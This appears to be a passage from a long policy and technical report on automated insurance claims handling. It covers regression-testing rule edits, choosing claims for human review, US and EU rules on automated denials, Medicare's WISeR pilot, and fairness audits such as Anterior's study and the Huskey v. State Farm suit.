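An edit had to pass a two-part test on past cases with known answers. The first part asks whether it clearly reduces the type of error that prompted it. Among 4,561 cases that the software should have cleared, the edit removed 287 false flags and added 4, a reduction of

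(287 − 4) ÷ 4,561 ≈ 6.2 percentage points

with a 95% interval of 5.5 to 6.9. The whole interval is above zero, so the edit passed. The second part limits the damage elsewhere by requiring that no more than 0.5% of previously correct decisions turn wrong. The software had decided 6,696 cases correctly, so the limit was 33. The edit would have turned 864 of them wrong, or 12.9%, mostly by clearing owners it should have flagged, and the test blocked it.

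Without the known answers, this edit would have looked like an improvement, because analysts would have seen 287 fewer false flags and a 5% check would have found only about 43 of the roughly 860 owners wrongly cleared. The program later proposed the right fix, which was to check the stake along the whole chain. This reduced false flags by 26 points and made only 21 correct decisions wrong.

Akhtyamov ran the simulation 90 times, varying the kind and size of the rule change. The two-part test accepted 144 of 7,449 proposed edits, and none increased errors on a second set of past cases. When the program only required an edit to reduce the visible errors, it accepted 550, of which 309 were harmful. In 49 of the 90 runs, the software missed more than 10% of the cases it should have flagged. For one kind of rule change, it missed 80% of them on average, even though its rate of false flags was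 only 2%.

The clean record of the two-part test is weaker evidence than the failures that occurred without it. The second set of cases came from the same stream as the first, and the same rule determined the answers to both, so an edit that passed on one set would nearly always pass on the other. The right repair was also always among the options, which isn't guaranteed when an insurer's staff or language model writes repairs in free text.

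The test can be too strict as well. When a rule change affected many cases at once, random noise in the simulation pushed even the right repair over the 0.5% limit, and the software recovered in only five of ten runs. With the limit doubled to 1%, it recovered in all ten. No harmful edit got through at either limit, so the experiment doesn't show how loose the limit could safely be.

Past cases are useful for testing a repair only if their answers follow the current rules. When Akhtyamov kept the answers from before the rule change, the test rejected all 8,490 proposed edits, including the right one 470 times. An insurer that changes its policy wording or has to follow a new court ruling needs to work out what it would owe on old claims under the new rules before it tests a repair on them.

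### Release, monitoring and rollback

Before releasing a new version of the system, the insurer can run it alongside the old one on incoming claims. If the two differ on 150 out of 10,000 claims, people can review all 150 and see whether the new version handles them better. The comparison doesn't reveal errors that both versions make.

A fall in overrides after a repair is released is poor evidence that the repair worked, especially if it lets more claims skip review. If 400 claims a month now skip review and the software decides four of them wrongly, a random 5% check covers 20 files and has only about a 19% chance of including any of the four. Randomly checking 200 of the 400 in the first month raises the chance to about 94%. It is worth checking a large share of the claims affected by the repair for a few weeks, then returning to the ordinary rate.

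Undoing a change is easiest if the insurer releases one named edit at a time and keeps the previous version. For this reason, Akhtyamov argues that regulated firms should let a system change only its instructions, tools and rules, and keep the underlying model fixed. An insurer can return to an older model after retraining, but it can't remove one bad lesson and keep the rest. Akhtyamov acknowledges that if an outside company runs and updates the model, the software's behavior can change even though the insurer has edited nothing. Running the same test claims every day would help reveal such changes.

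Restoring the old version affects only future claims. The insurer also has to find the claims that the faulty version decided, reopen them, and write to the people it wrongly refused. It can find these claims if each record includes the version number.

### Which claims to send to people

People can't review every claim, so the insurer's choice of which ones to review determines which errors it can learn from. At the insurer that Kumar and colleagues studied, auditors could check about 200 of the 5,000 claims that arrived daily. Auditors find the most errors per hour when they review the most suspicious claims. But Kumar and colleagues noted that these reviews mostly confirm what the model already predicts, so it may improve little.

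They tried sending auditors the claims on which the model was least certain, a standard method called uncertainty sampling. It did little or no better than random selection, possibly because those claims are often too unusual to be informative about the rest. Their system also let auditors mark which fields on a claim caused an error. Two of the three researchers returned to the subject a year later in Ghani and Kumar (2011), *Interactive learning for efficiently detecting errors in insurance claims*. However, corrections to individual fields do not reliably help. *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning* (2019), which combined experiments on people with simulations, found that letting users choose a text classifier's features did not improve it on average.

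Uncertainty is also a poor guide to which cases need review when the software is about as confident in its wrong decisions as in its correct ones. In Zha and colleagues' test on 139 parcel disputes, the deployed code reported high confidence for 72 of its 103 correct decisions and 23 of its 36 wrong ones. Reviewing only the 44 cases without high confidence would have found 13 errors and missed the other 23.

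Another option is to review the claims with the most money at stake. Chen, Hsu and Chen (2026) simulated this in *Revenue-sensitive evaluation of AI-assisted ICD-10-CM coding and human-AI collaboration*, using 19,827 admissions to a Boston hospital. Software assigned each admission diagnosis codes, which help determine the hospital's payment. They scored each admission by adding the weights of the codes the software missed to half the weights of the codes it wrongly added, then multiplying the sum by the admission's payment weight. An admission with a payment weight of 2, two missed codes weighted 1.5 each and one extra code weighted 2 would score 2 × (3 + 1), or 8.

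| How the simulation chose 20% of admissions for review | Reduction in revenue-weighted error |
|---|---|
| Highest estimated error score | 43.2% |
| Lowest model confidence | 19.7% |
| Random | 20.0% |

In the simulation, randomly reviewing a fifth of admissions removed about a fifth of the error. Reviewing the cases with the lowest model confidence did no better. The confidence scores were accurate, but they measured how likely a code was to be wrong, not how much the mistake mattered. Choosing cases by value came close to the best possible reduction of 47.4%, which would require knowing the errors in advance. The simulation assumed that reviewers correct every error. If they missed 30% of errors, value-based review would reduce the error by 30.2%, still more than random review with perfect reviewers.

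The advantage of value-based review comes partly from the simulation's design, because the score used to choose the cases was almost the same as the one used to judge the results. The score also doesn't measure money lost. When Chen and colleagues removed 20 codes one at a time from the records, only six of the removals ever changed an admission's payment group under the US system.

For an insurer, the bigger problem is deciding whose losses to count when ranking claims for review. Chen and colleagues gave missed codes twice the weight of extra ones because missed codes can cost a hospital revenue. An insurer that ranked claims by its own possible losses would send human reviewers large payments and hardly any denials. Even a ranking by claim size would leave small wrong denials unreviewed, such as the denial of a $108 physical therapy claim that federal investigators found.

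Both methods also ignore whether a person would do better than the software. A method known as learning to defer takes this into account by estimating the error rates of both. If an error costs *L*, a review costs *c*, and the software and the adjuster are wrong with probabilities *p*ₛ and *p*ₕ, handing over the claim pays off when

*L* × (*p*ₛ − *p*ₕ) > *c*

In a hypothetical example, each claim is for $2,000 and each review costs $40. On disputed storm damage, the software might be wrong 20% of the time and adjusters 19%, so a review would save $20 on average, less than it costs. On burst pipes, the software might be wrong 6% of the time and adjusters 1%, so a review would save $100 on average. Uncertainty sampling would send adjusters the storm claims, while learning to defer would send them the burst pipe claims.

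The insurer needs correct answers for claims that both the software and an adjuster have decided in order to estimate these error rates. It has to keep updating the estimates because adjusters may make more mistakes once they receive more files from the system. The loss *L* also has to include the claimant's loss from a wrong denial, or the method will favor the insurer as the earlier review threshold did.

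Every targeted method also needs a random share, because otherwise some claims would never reach a person and the insurer could not find out that its estimates were wrong. With 1,000 reviews a month, the insurer might choose 800 by expected benefit and draw 200 at random from the remaining claims. When it calculates error rates or retrains a model, it has to weight each reviewed claim by the inverse of its chance of selection, as in the earlier audit of 200 approvals and 200 denials. The random share can't be too small, because a claim with a 2% chance of selection counts as 50 claims, and at that weight a single unusual claim can distort the result.

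## Automated denials and the rules on human decisions

A public dispute about denials also centers on which claims are sent to people. Insurers say that a person, not AI, decides whether to deny a claim. Critics reply that software selects the claims that person sees. Most of the new laws regulate the denial itself but not how claims are selected for human review.

### Does software deny claims?

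In July 2026, UnitedHealth Group's chief financial officer, Wayne DeVeydt, told reporters that AI does not determine whether the company approves or denies care. TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex* adds that Cigna and Aetna also say they never use AI to deny claims or care. In the same article, Stacie Sutter of Ensemble Health Partners accepts that such statements are technically true, but says that software approves straightforward requests and sends the rest for closer review, and so "determines which cases enter the denial risk pathway". Her company handles billing for hospitals and doctors, so it has an interest in the dispute.

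The insurers' argument depends on three assumptions: a person signs every denial, the signer makes the decision, and choosing which requests the signer sees is not part of deciding them.

A person probably signs most denials for lack of medical necessity. But fixed rules reject duplicate bills and late claims without human review, and a statement about AI may not cover these rules. A few health insurers told regulators that they already used AI to review authorization requests for denial, though a person may check the output.

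A signature on a denial doesn't show that the signer made the decision. Cigna doctors reportedly spent 1.2 seconds on each denial they signed, but the company had in effect already decided the claims through its list of acceptable codes.

Whether routing causes denials is harder to determine. Suppose an insurer's clinicians used to review all 10,000 requests a month and denied 700. The insurer now lets software approve 8,000 of them without clinician review. If the clinicians judge the other 2,000 as before, they might deny 600, while the software approves the other 100 requests they would have denied. In that case, routing has caused no new denials and has prevented 100.

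Routing adds denials if it changes how clinicians judge requests or which services the insurer reviews. If clinicians deny 36% of the 2,000 requests instead of 30% because they know the software did not approve them, they deny 720, more than before the software was introduced. Cheap screening may also lead an insurer to require authorization for services it used to cover without it. Bair (2026) writes in *AI-Assisted Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare* that software can become "the default gatekeeper" because of its speed and scale and reviewers' growing dependence on its output.

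Sutter wants insurers to publish separate denial and reversal rates for requests that software routes to clinicians and those it doesn't. That would help doctors, who now have to guess which details will get a request approved automatically. But it wouldn't show whether routing causes denials, because the routed requests are already harder. An insurer could find out by mixing requests that the software would have approved into some clinicians' queues, so that those clinicians no longer take a request's arrival as a sign of a problem. If they denied fewer of the requests the software had routed than their colleagues did, the difference would measure the effect of that sign.

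### Medicare Advantage

Federal rules for Medicare Advantage address this kind of influence most directly. eCFR's *Benefits and Beneficiary Protections* (2026), as in force in July 2026, requires an insurer to consider Medicare's coverage criteria and the patient's medical history, physician recommendations and clinical notes when deciding whether care is medically necessary. The insurer must also involve its medical director where appropriate.

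CMS's *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024) explains how this passage, which doesn't mention AI, applies to software. An algorithm may assist with a coverage decision, but it may not base that decision on a larger data set instead of the individual patient's record.

The memo's main example closely resembles the dispute over nH Predict. An insurer may use software to predict how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility, but it may not end coverage based on the prediction alone. It must first reassess the patient and find that she no longer meets the criteria for that level of care. If she files a fast appeal, the insurer must prove that ending coverage was correct.

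Insurers may write their own coverage criteria only where Medicare's are not fully established, and they must publish those criteria and the supporting evidence on a website without a paywall. The memo concludes that AI must not change these criteria over time. An insurer that regularly retrained a model on its past denials could break this rule unintentionally.

In the preamble to the 2023 rule, CMS (2023) noted that the law's requirement for timely determinations covers decisions about payment after treatment as well as prior authorization. A separate regulation, section 422.566(d), requires a physician or another suitably qualified professional to review a request before the insurer denies it for lack of medical necessity. But the medical necessity rules don't stop software from denying care without human review when a provider is outside the insurer's network or failed to request authorization.

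Outsiders can rarely tell whether an insurer considered a patient's circumstances. In the law review note *AI-Generated Denials*, Ziegler (2026) argues that AI has made insurers' decisions less accurate and more opaque, and that the government must demand more information from insurers.

### California, Arizona and other states

California's SB 1120 took effect in January 2025. According to the unofficial copy in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), the law covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer can't avoid it by using software with fixed rules. The software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may decide whether care is medically necessary, and they must consider the patient's history and circumstances and the treating provider's recommendation,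 so a doctor who signs a batch of decisions without opening the files would break the law.

The ban on delay could affect how software routes requests to clinicians. If software approves one request in minutes and leaves another waiting for a clinician, it has arguably delayed the second. But the same law gives insurers up to five business days to decide ordinary requests and 72 hours for urgent ones, so a court might find that a wait within those limits is lawful.

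California also makes individual decisions easier to trace by requiring written denials to doctors to include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. The state can inspect the software, and insurers must periodically review its performance. According to CalMatters (2024), willfully violating the health plan act that SB 1120 amends is a crime.

Arizona regulates the doctor's conduct rather than the software. The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to individually review every denial of a claim or prior authorization based on medical necessity. The director must exercise independent medical judgment and "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source". This restriction therefore applies to recommendations from nurses as well as from models.

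An earlier version of the bill published by the Arizona Legislature would have banned AI from denying any request that involved medical judgment. Lawmakers dropped that wording, but the bill's sponsor, Julie Willoughby, told Fox News that the law ensures "a doctor, not a computer" makes medical decisions. The law makes batch signing hard to defend because the director has to review each denial. But the word "solely" leaves room for a director to glance at the file and then follow the software.

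Arizona already required a medical director to make prior authorization denials in writing and sign them, according to the Arizona House of Representatives' official summary, *HB 2175*. The state has since dropped the signature requirement. ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health Insurance Denial Rules* notes that insurers must still keep an internal record of which director was responsible. That record doesn't prove that the director exercised independent judgment.

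Texas, Maryland and Nebraska also passed laws in 2025 that limit AI in health coverage decisions. In Florida, a bill that would have required human review of every claim denial passed the House but failed in the Senate. IBTimes UK reports that the bill's sponsor, Hillary Cassel, wanted a qualified person to verify the information AI produced. Insurers replied that they are legally responsible for claims whether or not they use AI, but that responsibility gives them little reason to be careful about denials that nobody contests.

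State laws cover only part of the market because federal law largely displaces them for Medicare Advantage and for employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves. An executive order that President Trump signed in December 2025 also directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot itself repeal a state law, and Arizona's would be harder to challenge under the order because it doesn't mention AI.

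For motor and home claims, the main protections are older state laws on unfair claims practices, which typically forbid an insurer to refuse a claim without a reasonable investigation and require it to explain a denial. A rule could fail that standard if it denied a driver's claim for a lapsed policy without checking whether she had paid during her grace period. In a model bulletin of December 2023, the insurance commissioners reminded insurers that such laws apply to decisions made with AI, and said they expected insurers to keep a written program for governing it. The bulletin applies only where a state's regulator issues it, and it doesn't require a person to make denials. Regulators in 12 states are also piloting an AI Systems Evaluation Tool, which PYMNTS describes as a way to assess how insurers use AI in claims, underwriting and fraud detection. Such a tool may help regulators find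 problems, but it doesn't create new limits on denials.

### European law

Article 22 of Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies to every line of insurance, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. An insurer may still automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract, the law authorizes it or the customer explicitly consents. When the insurer relies on the contract or on consent, the customer can give her side, contest the decision and demand that a person intervene. The conditions are stricter for decisions based on health data, which generally require explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest.

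The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender draws strongly on it. The case involved a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender a poor score for her. The court rejected SCHUFA's argument that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. By the same reasoning, a fraud score could count as an automated decision even if an adjuster signs the denial.

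It is less clear how far the ruling extends to software that an insurer runs itself. The court was concerned that customers would otherwise have no protection, because the lender could not explain how the agency had calculated the score. An insurer that owns the model can't make that excuse, so a court might look only at its final decision.

The EU's AI Act gives claimants less protection. Its list of high-risk uses, as adopted in 2024, includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not claims handling. The list also includes systems that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits and health services, which may cover systems used by some public health insurers. A private motor insurer's claims software falls outside both entries.

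### The four workflow designs under these rules

The table applies the rules to the four workflow designs described earlier. "Medical denial" means a denial for lack of medical necessity, and the middle column covers Medicare Advantage, California and Arizona. The entries are interpretations because courts have tested little of this.

| Design | Medical denials | Other denials, including motor and home | Record that would help prove compliance |
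|---|---|---|---|
| A: the system denies by rule | Barred | Generally lawful in the US after a reasonable investigation; restricted by Article 22 in the EU | Version of the rule, facts it used, steps taken to verify them, explanation sent |
| B: the system proposes, a human signs | Lawful if a qualified clinician reviews the individual case; in Arizona, a medical director | Generally lawful in the US; Article 22 may apply if the human draws strongly on the proposal | Original proposal, documents opened, time spent, reviewer's own reasons |
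| C: the system only chooses which claims a human sees | A clinician must make any denial; the choice itself mostly escapes, though California's ban on delay may apply | The choice mostly escapes in the US; Article 22 may cover a score that strongly influences the denial | Score and threshold, waiting time, results for a random sample of claims |
| D: the system approves alone, only a human denies | Lawful if a qualified clinician judges the case individually | Generally lawful | Reason for referral, waiting time, evidence the clinician used |

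Rules that require a clinician probably cover only a small share of payment denials. Among plans on HealthCare.gov, few denials cited medical necessity, though some labeled "other" may also have involved medical judgment. Insurers also have some control over the label. If a bill's diagnosis code isn't on the insurer's list for a test, the insurer can deny the claim because the test was unnecessary, which requires a clinician, or because the codes don't match, which may not.

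### WISeR, the Medicare pilot

The federal pilot program WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) tests design D in traditional Medicare, which had rarely required prior authorization. It began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is due to run through 2031. In each state, a private technology company reviews requests for 13 types of service, including skin substitutes, nerve stimulators and steroid injections for back pain.

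Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), a doctor may request authorization before treatment, and the vendor normally answers within three days, or two if a delay could endanger the patient. An approval lasts 120 days. Before issuing a refusal (a "non-affirmation"), the vendor must have a clinician conduct a medical review and "confirm" that the request fails Medicare's criteria. "Confirm" seems to mean that the clinician starts from a proposed refusal, the situation in which automation bias is most likely.

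A vendor can also dismiss a request, for example because the patient's Medicare number is missing or the request is a duplicate. The vendor does not review dismissed requests for medical necessity, so the clinician requirement does not apply to them, but the patient still has no authorization.

A doctor who skips authorization can still treat the patient and submit a claim, but Medicare holds the payment while the vendor reviews the claim. The doctor has 45 days to send the records, and the vendor decides within three days of receiving them. If no records arrive, Medicare's payment contractor denies the claim.

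Refusal letters must explain the decision in detail, but the guide's list of required contents doesn't include the clinician's name. Bair proposes a "denial trace" that would identify the exact coverage criterion and the part the request failed, list the missing documents, and include a statement from the reviewing clinician. It would also show whether the denial was based on missing paperwork, medical necessity or a treatment the patient should have tried first. Regulators could then count the reasons for denial and see whether one vendor relied heavily on a single missing field.

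Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and ask to speak with another clinician. But DLA Piper (2026) notes that they can formally appeal only after providing the treatment and submitting a claim. Appeal statistics therefore exclude patients who give up after a refusal.

### How the vendors earn money

Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, vendors receive a share of the savings from refused requests and denied claims. To calculate the payment for a refused request, CMS starts with the average amount Medicare spends on the service in the region, then applies a discount, a payment rate and a quality adjustment. The document describes no payment for an approval.

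Suppose the regional average after the discount is $5,000 and the payment rate is 10% (both figures are invented). The vendor would then earn $500 for a refusal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that sued for records about the program, reports that low quality scores reduce payments by only 5% to 10%, so the vendor would still receive at least $450. That reduction seems too small to discourage wrong refusals.

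A stronger deterrent is that the vendor loses the whole payment if a resubmission or an appeal overturns the refusal. CMS also pays only once per patient for a given service. If doctors successfully contested nine out of ten wrong refusals, the vendor would earn an average of $50 per wrong refusal, perhaps less than the cost of handling the resubmissions. If they successfully contested three out of ten, it would earn $350. The incentive to refuse is therefore strongest where doctors and patients are least likely to contest refusals. CMS also audits decisions and can remove a vendor from the program, so the vendor's risk depends on how many uncontested refusals CMS reviews.

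DLA Piper points to a precedent. CMS once paid auditors contingency fees, which led to denials and a large backlog of appeals.

### What happened in 2026

The best available approval figures come from Texas. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* cites a Washington Post report that about 62% of requests there were initially approved, rising to 84% after a physician reviewed the rest. *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, from the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, describes the 62% as approvals on the doctor's first try, which would mean 38% of requests were first refused. But if a physician reviewed those requests before any refusal went out, as the program requires, only 16% were refused.

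On either reading, physician review led to approval of 22 of every 38 requests that had not been approved at first, or 58%. Some may have succeeded because the requesting doctor sent more documents, so the 58% is not an error rate. The vendor in Texas, Cohere Health, says its technology is "never used to deny care". That could be true if software issued the first approvals and physicians decided everything else.

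A refusal rate of 16% would be somewhat above the 12% that Becker's Payer Issues' *Where prior authorization stands* gives for Medicare Advantage in 2025, but CMS chose the WISeR services because it suspected waste, so a higher rate is not surprising. EFF reports that two vendors refused over 20,000 requests in the first three months, but calculating a refusal rate also requires the total number of requests. In a June 2026 letter published by Rep. DelBene's office (2026), members of Congress asked CMS for figures on approvals, refusals, dismissals and appeal rates by state, which suggests that CMS had not published them.

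Doctors also provided fewer of the targeted services. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) summarizes an October research letter in the medical journal JAMA by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett. From 2024–2025 to the first half of 2026, back injections in the six WISeR states fell by 15.0% and the remaining targeted services by 19.5%, both relative to other states.

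The comparison removes nationwide trends, but it can't distinguish care that was refused from care that patients and doctors never requested. It also measures the whole authorization program, so it doesn't show how much AI contributed to the decline. Neprash said the researchers can't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

Some necessary care was probably delayed. A report from Sen. Cantwell's office cites an April survey by the Washington State Hospital Association, which found that procedures that used to take about two weeks took four to eight. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who had received the same back injection for several years. He had to make two trips, with 10 hours of driving, for an injection that used to take one trip. The hospital association has an interest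 in the outcome and Curry is only one patient, but CMS also had concerns. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that within three months the agency had sent at least four of the six vendors requests for information or corrective action plans.

CMS defends WISeR by saying that it targets abuse and keeps the existing coverage rules. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* cites KFF's finding that skin substitutes accounted for $10.3 billion of the $12.3 billion Medicare spent on the WISeR services in 2024. The average price per service had risen from about $2,300 to $21,200 in five years. But authorization only limits how often doctors use a product, and KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* predicts a modest effect in the first year, partly because price drives the spending growth.

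Virtix Health, the program's vendor in Washington state, reports in *July WISeR Updates* (2026) that providers with an approval rate of at least 80% received a one-year exemption from review starting in June. This spares them paperwork, but it also removes many of the easiest requests from review. Approval rates may therefore fall even if the vendors judge the remaining requests as before.

Senate Democrats' attempt to end WISeR failed over the summer, and TechTarget reports that CMS plans to add services to it. A House bill from December 2025, the Ban AI Denials in Medicare Act, would prohibit WISeR and similar trials of prior authorization in traditional Medicare.

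### Requiring a human only for denials

The strongest argument for requiring human review only for denials is that it reserves limited staff time for the decisions where claimants have the most to lose. Suppose an insurer receives a million requests a year and software can approve 88% of them. If a physician costs $150 an hour and spends 20 minutes reviewing each of the other 120,000, the reviews cost $6 million a year. Reviewing every request would cost $50 million and delay patients whose care nobody questions. Ensemble says a fully automated process it runs with a national insurer answers radiology requests within an hour and has a 92% success rate, though Ensemble doesn't define success.

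The rule also makes small claims expensive to deny, and Cigna reportedly wanted to avoid ordinary reviews for that reason. Some insurers will pay small claims they don't owe, and premiums will rise slightly. But claimants with small bills, who seldom appeal, will get some protection from careless denials.

But the cost also gives the insurer a reason to shorten the reviews. Cutting them from 20 minutes to two would save $5.4 million a year, and a doctor's name would still be on every denial. An insurer could also leave a request waiting, ask for more documents or dismiss it on a technicality, and the patient may give up in the meantime. If the law defines a denial narrowly, the insurer can do any of this without a clinician. California's deadlines and its ban on software that delays or modifies care address part of this problem.

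Wrong approvals receive little attention under this rule. In payment claims they mostly cost the insurer money, but approving an unnecessary operation can also hurt the patient. Checking a random sample of approvals would reveal such errors with far less work than reviewing them all.

Requiring a clinician for denials that involve medical judgment seems worth the cost, provided regulators check the quality of the reviews. They could randomly select a few hundred denials each year, have independent clinicians decide them again, and compare the results with the documents the first reviewer opened. Requiring a clinician's signature would add little to a denial based on a date or a duplicate bill. In those cases, claimants would probably benefit more from a clear explanation and an easy way to reach someone who can correct the record.

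## Unequal errors between groups of claimants

An insurer could learn from a random audit that it wrongly denies few claims, yet not notice that most of the wrongful denials fall on one group, such as disabled claimants or the residents of certain neighborhoods. To check for this, the insurer first has to define equal treatment, and the same decisions can count as equal under one common definition and unequal under another.

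### Three standards that can conflict

The simplest standard of fairness between groups is equal denial rates, meaning that the insurer denies the same share of claims in each group. Another is equal wrong-denial rates, meaning that the insurer denies the same share of valid claims (those it owes payment on) in each group. A third is equal accuracy, meaning that the software agrees with human reviewers equally often in each group.

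In this invented example, the human reviewers are always right:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Valid claims | 900 | 800 |
| Valid claims the software denies | 18 | 40 |
| Invalid claims the software pays | 32 | 10 |
| Denial rate | 8.6% | 23% |
| Wrong-denial rate | 2% | 5% |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |

The software makes 50 errors in each group, so it meets the accuracy standard. But it denies valid claims from Group B two and a half times as often as valid claims from Group A. Most of its errors in Group B are denials, while most in Group A are payments the insurer didn't owe.

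Even software that made no errors would still deny 10% of Group A's claims and 20% of Group B's, because those are the shares of invalid claims. Raising Group A's rate to 20% would require denying 100 valid claims. Equal wrong-denial rates don't guarantee equal accuracy. If the software denied 5% of valid claims and paid 20% of invalid ones in both groups, its accuracy would be 93.5% for Group A and 92% for Group B.

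The standards also require different information. An insurer can compare denial rates without knowing which claims should have been paid, but a gap doesn't show whether the denials were wrong. To compare wrong-denial rates, it needs to know the correct decisions for random samples of both denied and paid claims. To measure accuracy against human reviewers, it needs only the reviewers' decisions, which may be unfair. If reviewers wrongly denied 2% of Group A's valid claims and 5% of Group B's, software that copied them exactly would score 100% for both groups.

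Flitter (2022), in *Where State Farm Sees ‘a Lot of Fraud,’ Black Customers See Discrimination*, reports that Darryl Williams, who owned a six-apartment building on Chicago's South Side, filed a claim with State Farm after a pipe burst in 2017. He said the adjuster didn't believe him and told him, "We have a lot of fraud in your area." This is only his account, but if an insurer measured its software's accuracy against such decisions, software that flagged claims from the same neighborhood as suspicious would look accurate.

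### Anterior's test of its own software

Anterior, a company that makes prior authorization software, chose the accuracy standard. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane, 2026) describes an evaluation using 7,166 requests covered by 27 medical guidelines. The software follows design D because it either recommends approval or escalates the request to a person, and never recommends denial. Licensed nurses reviewed every request and also chose between approval and escalation.

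The researchers counted every disagreement between the software and the nurse as an error by the software. By this count, the software made 230 false approvals and 203 unnecessary escalations, an overall error rate of 6.0%. The researchers took patients' characteristics from the medical records and used the type of health plan as a rough measure of income.

| Groups compared | Cases | Error rates | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
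|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 6,505 | 5.8% and 6.3% | −0.5 (−1.74 to 0.65) |
| Ages 22–50 and 51 or over | 6,786 | 5.8% and 6.3% | −0.5 (−1.69 to 0.71) |
| Non-white and white patients | 920 | 6.7% and 7.3% | −0.6 (−4.82 to 3.68) |
| Medicaid or marketplace plans, and commercial or employer plans | 1,929 | 5.9% and 5.7% | +0.1 (−2.55 to 2.83) |

Before the analysis, Selvaraj and colleagues set a tolerance of five percentage points either way and decided to treat a difference as negligible if its whole interval fell inside that range. They also adjusted for the guideline each request fell under, because a group with many requests under an error-prone guideline would otherwise look badly treated. The adjusted differences for sex, age and type of plan were all below 0.6 points, with intervals well inside the tolerance.

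The result for race is inconclusive, as the paper acknowledges. Records rarely mentioned race, so 86.9% of cases had no usable information on it, and only 164 patients were recorded as non-white. For that group, an error rate of 6.7% means 11 errors. With so few cases, the test had only about a 51% chance of detecting a true difference of five percentage points. All three main adjusted intervals for race extended beyond the tolerance. The cases that did mention race may not be typical, since their combined error rate was about 7.2%.

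Selvaraj and colleagues reject equal approval rates as a goal because medical guidelines properly treat some groups differently. Diseases become more common with age, for example, and symptoms and recommended treatments can differ by sex. Forcing equal approval rates could mean approving requests that fail the guidelines or delaying requests that meet them.

This argument is convincing for age and sex but weaker for income and race. If a guideline requires six weeks of physical therapy before a scan, patients who can't take time off work will fail to meet it more often, and the software and the nurse will agree that they failed. The accuracy standard would count those escalations as correct, even if the requirement itself was unreasonable. Comparing approval rates would at least show the gap.

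The company also tested its own product and has an interest in a good result. Keeping the software version and the data fixed during the analysis made it harder to pick favorable results, but the paper reports no outside check. It does call for routine, independent audits.

Selvaraj and colleagues treated nurses' decisions as the correct answers, which is a more serious limit. They concede that these decisions may be inconsistent or biased. The nurses reviewed the cases after the software had processed them, and it is unclear from the paper whether they could see its recommendations. If they could, automation bias may have lowered the measured error rates.

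The group comparisons also combine two errors with different effects. A false approval usually gives the patient what she asked for, while an unnecessary escalation delays it. Groups with equal error totals could therefore still face unequal delays, as in the invented table. Of the requests that nurses would have approved, the software escalated 6.5% (203 of 3,104), but the paper doesn't break this figure down by group.

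The five-point tolerance is also generous when the average error rate is 6%. A group with an error rate of 10% could pass a comparison with a group at 6%, provided the sample was large enough. The test doesn't measure wrong denials, because only a person can deny a claim, after it has been escalated.

### Huskey v. State Farm

The best-known US lawsuit over race and claims software concerns extra scrutiny more than denial. Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner in Illinois, sued State Farm in December 2022, and Riian Wynn joined the suit in 2023. NYU School of Law, whose Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law helps represent them, calls it the first suit of its kind to use data about a specific insurer.

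Those data come from a 2021 survey by the polling company YouGov of 648 white and 151 Black customers with State Farm home insurance in six Midwestern states. The plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint*, which shares its title with the one against UnitedHealth, gives three results:

| Customers who reported | White | Black | Probability of such a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment within a month | 39% | 30% | Below 5% |
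| A request for more documents | 46% | 64% | Below 1% |
| Three or more contacts with staff | 49% | 58% | Below 10% |

The gap in document requests is the strongest result. If everyone in the survey answered that question, the 95% interval for the 18-point difference runs from about 9 to 27 points. The result for contacts is weak, and the complaint's categories for it, "one-to-three" and "three or more", overlap. The survey also asked how each claim ended, but the complaint reports no racial difference in outcomes, perhaps because the survey found none that was statistically significant.

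The survey isn't independent. According to a press report reprinted in the AI Incident Database, Deborah Archer, the NYU center's director, created it with a partner and is also one of the plaintiffs' lawyers.

The plaintiffs allege that software causes the disparities. They say State Farm has used algorithms since at least 2018 to predict fraud and sort claims by how much attention they need. The company pays "no touch" and "low touch" claims almost immediately and examines "high touch" claims more closely. This is design C, in which software selects what people review. The complaint alleges that these tools learn from biased past claims and use information that stands in for race.

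Software can produce racial disparities without a field for race. In Bloomberg Law's *AI's Racial Bias Claims Tested in Court as US Regulations Lag*, Mark Dredze, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, points out that addresses, jobs, purchases and even names are correlated with race. But this doesn't show that State Farm's software worked that way. The complaint calls it "the only plausible cause" of the disparities, which is too strong, because biased adjusters could have produced the same survey results.

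State Farm (2023) asked the court to dismiss the case. It called the survey's cut-offs "patently arbitrary" and said there was no sign that the survey controlled for anything except race. It also objected that the plaintiffs had not identified any particular algorithm or explained how it affected their claims.

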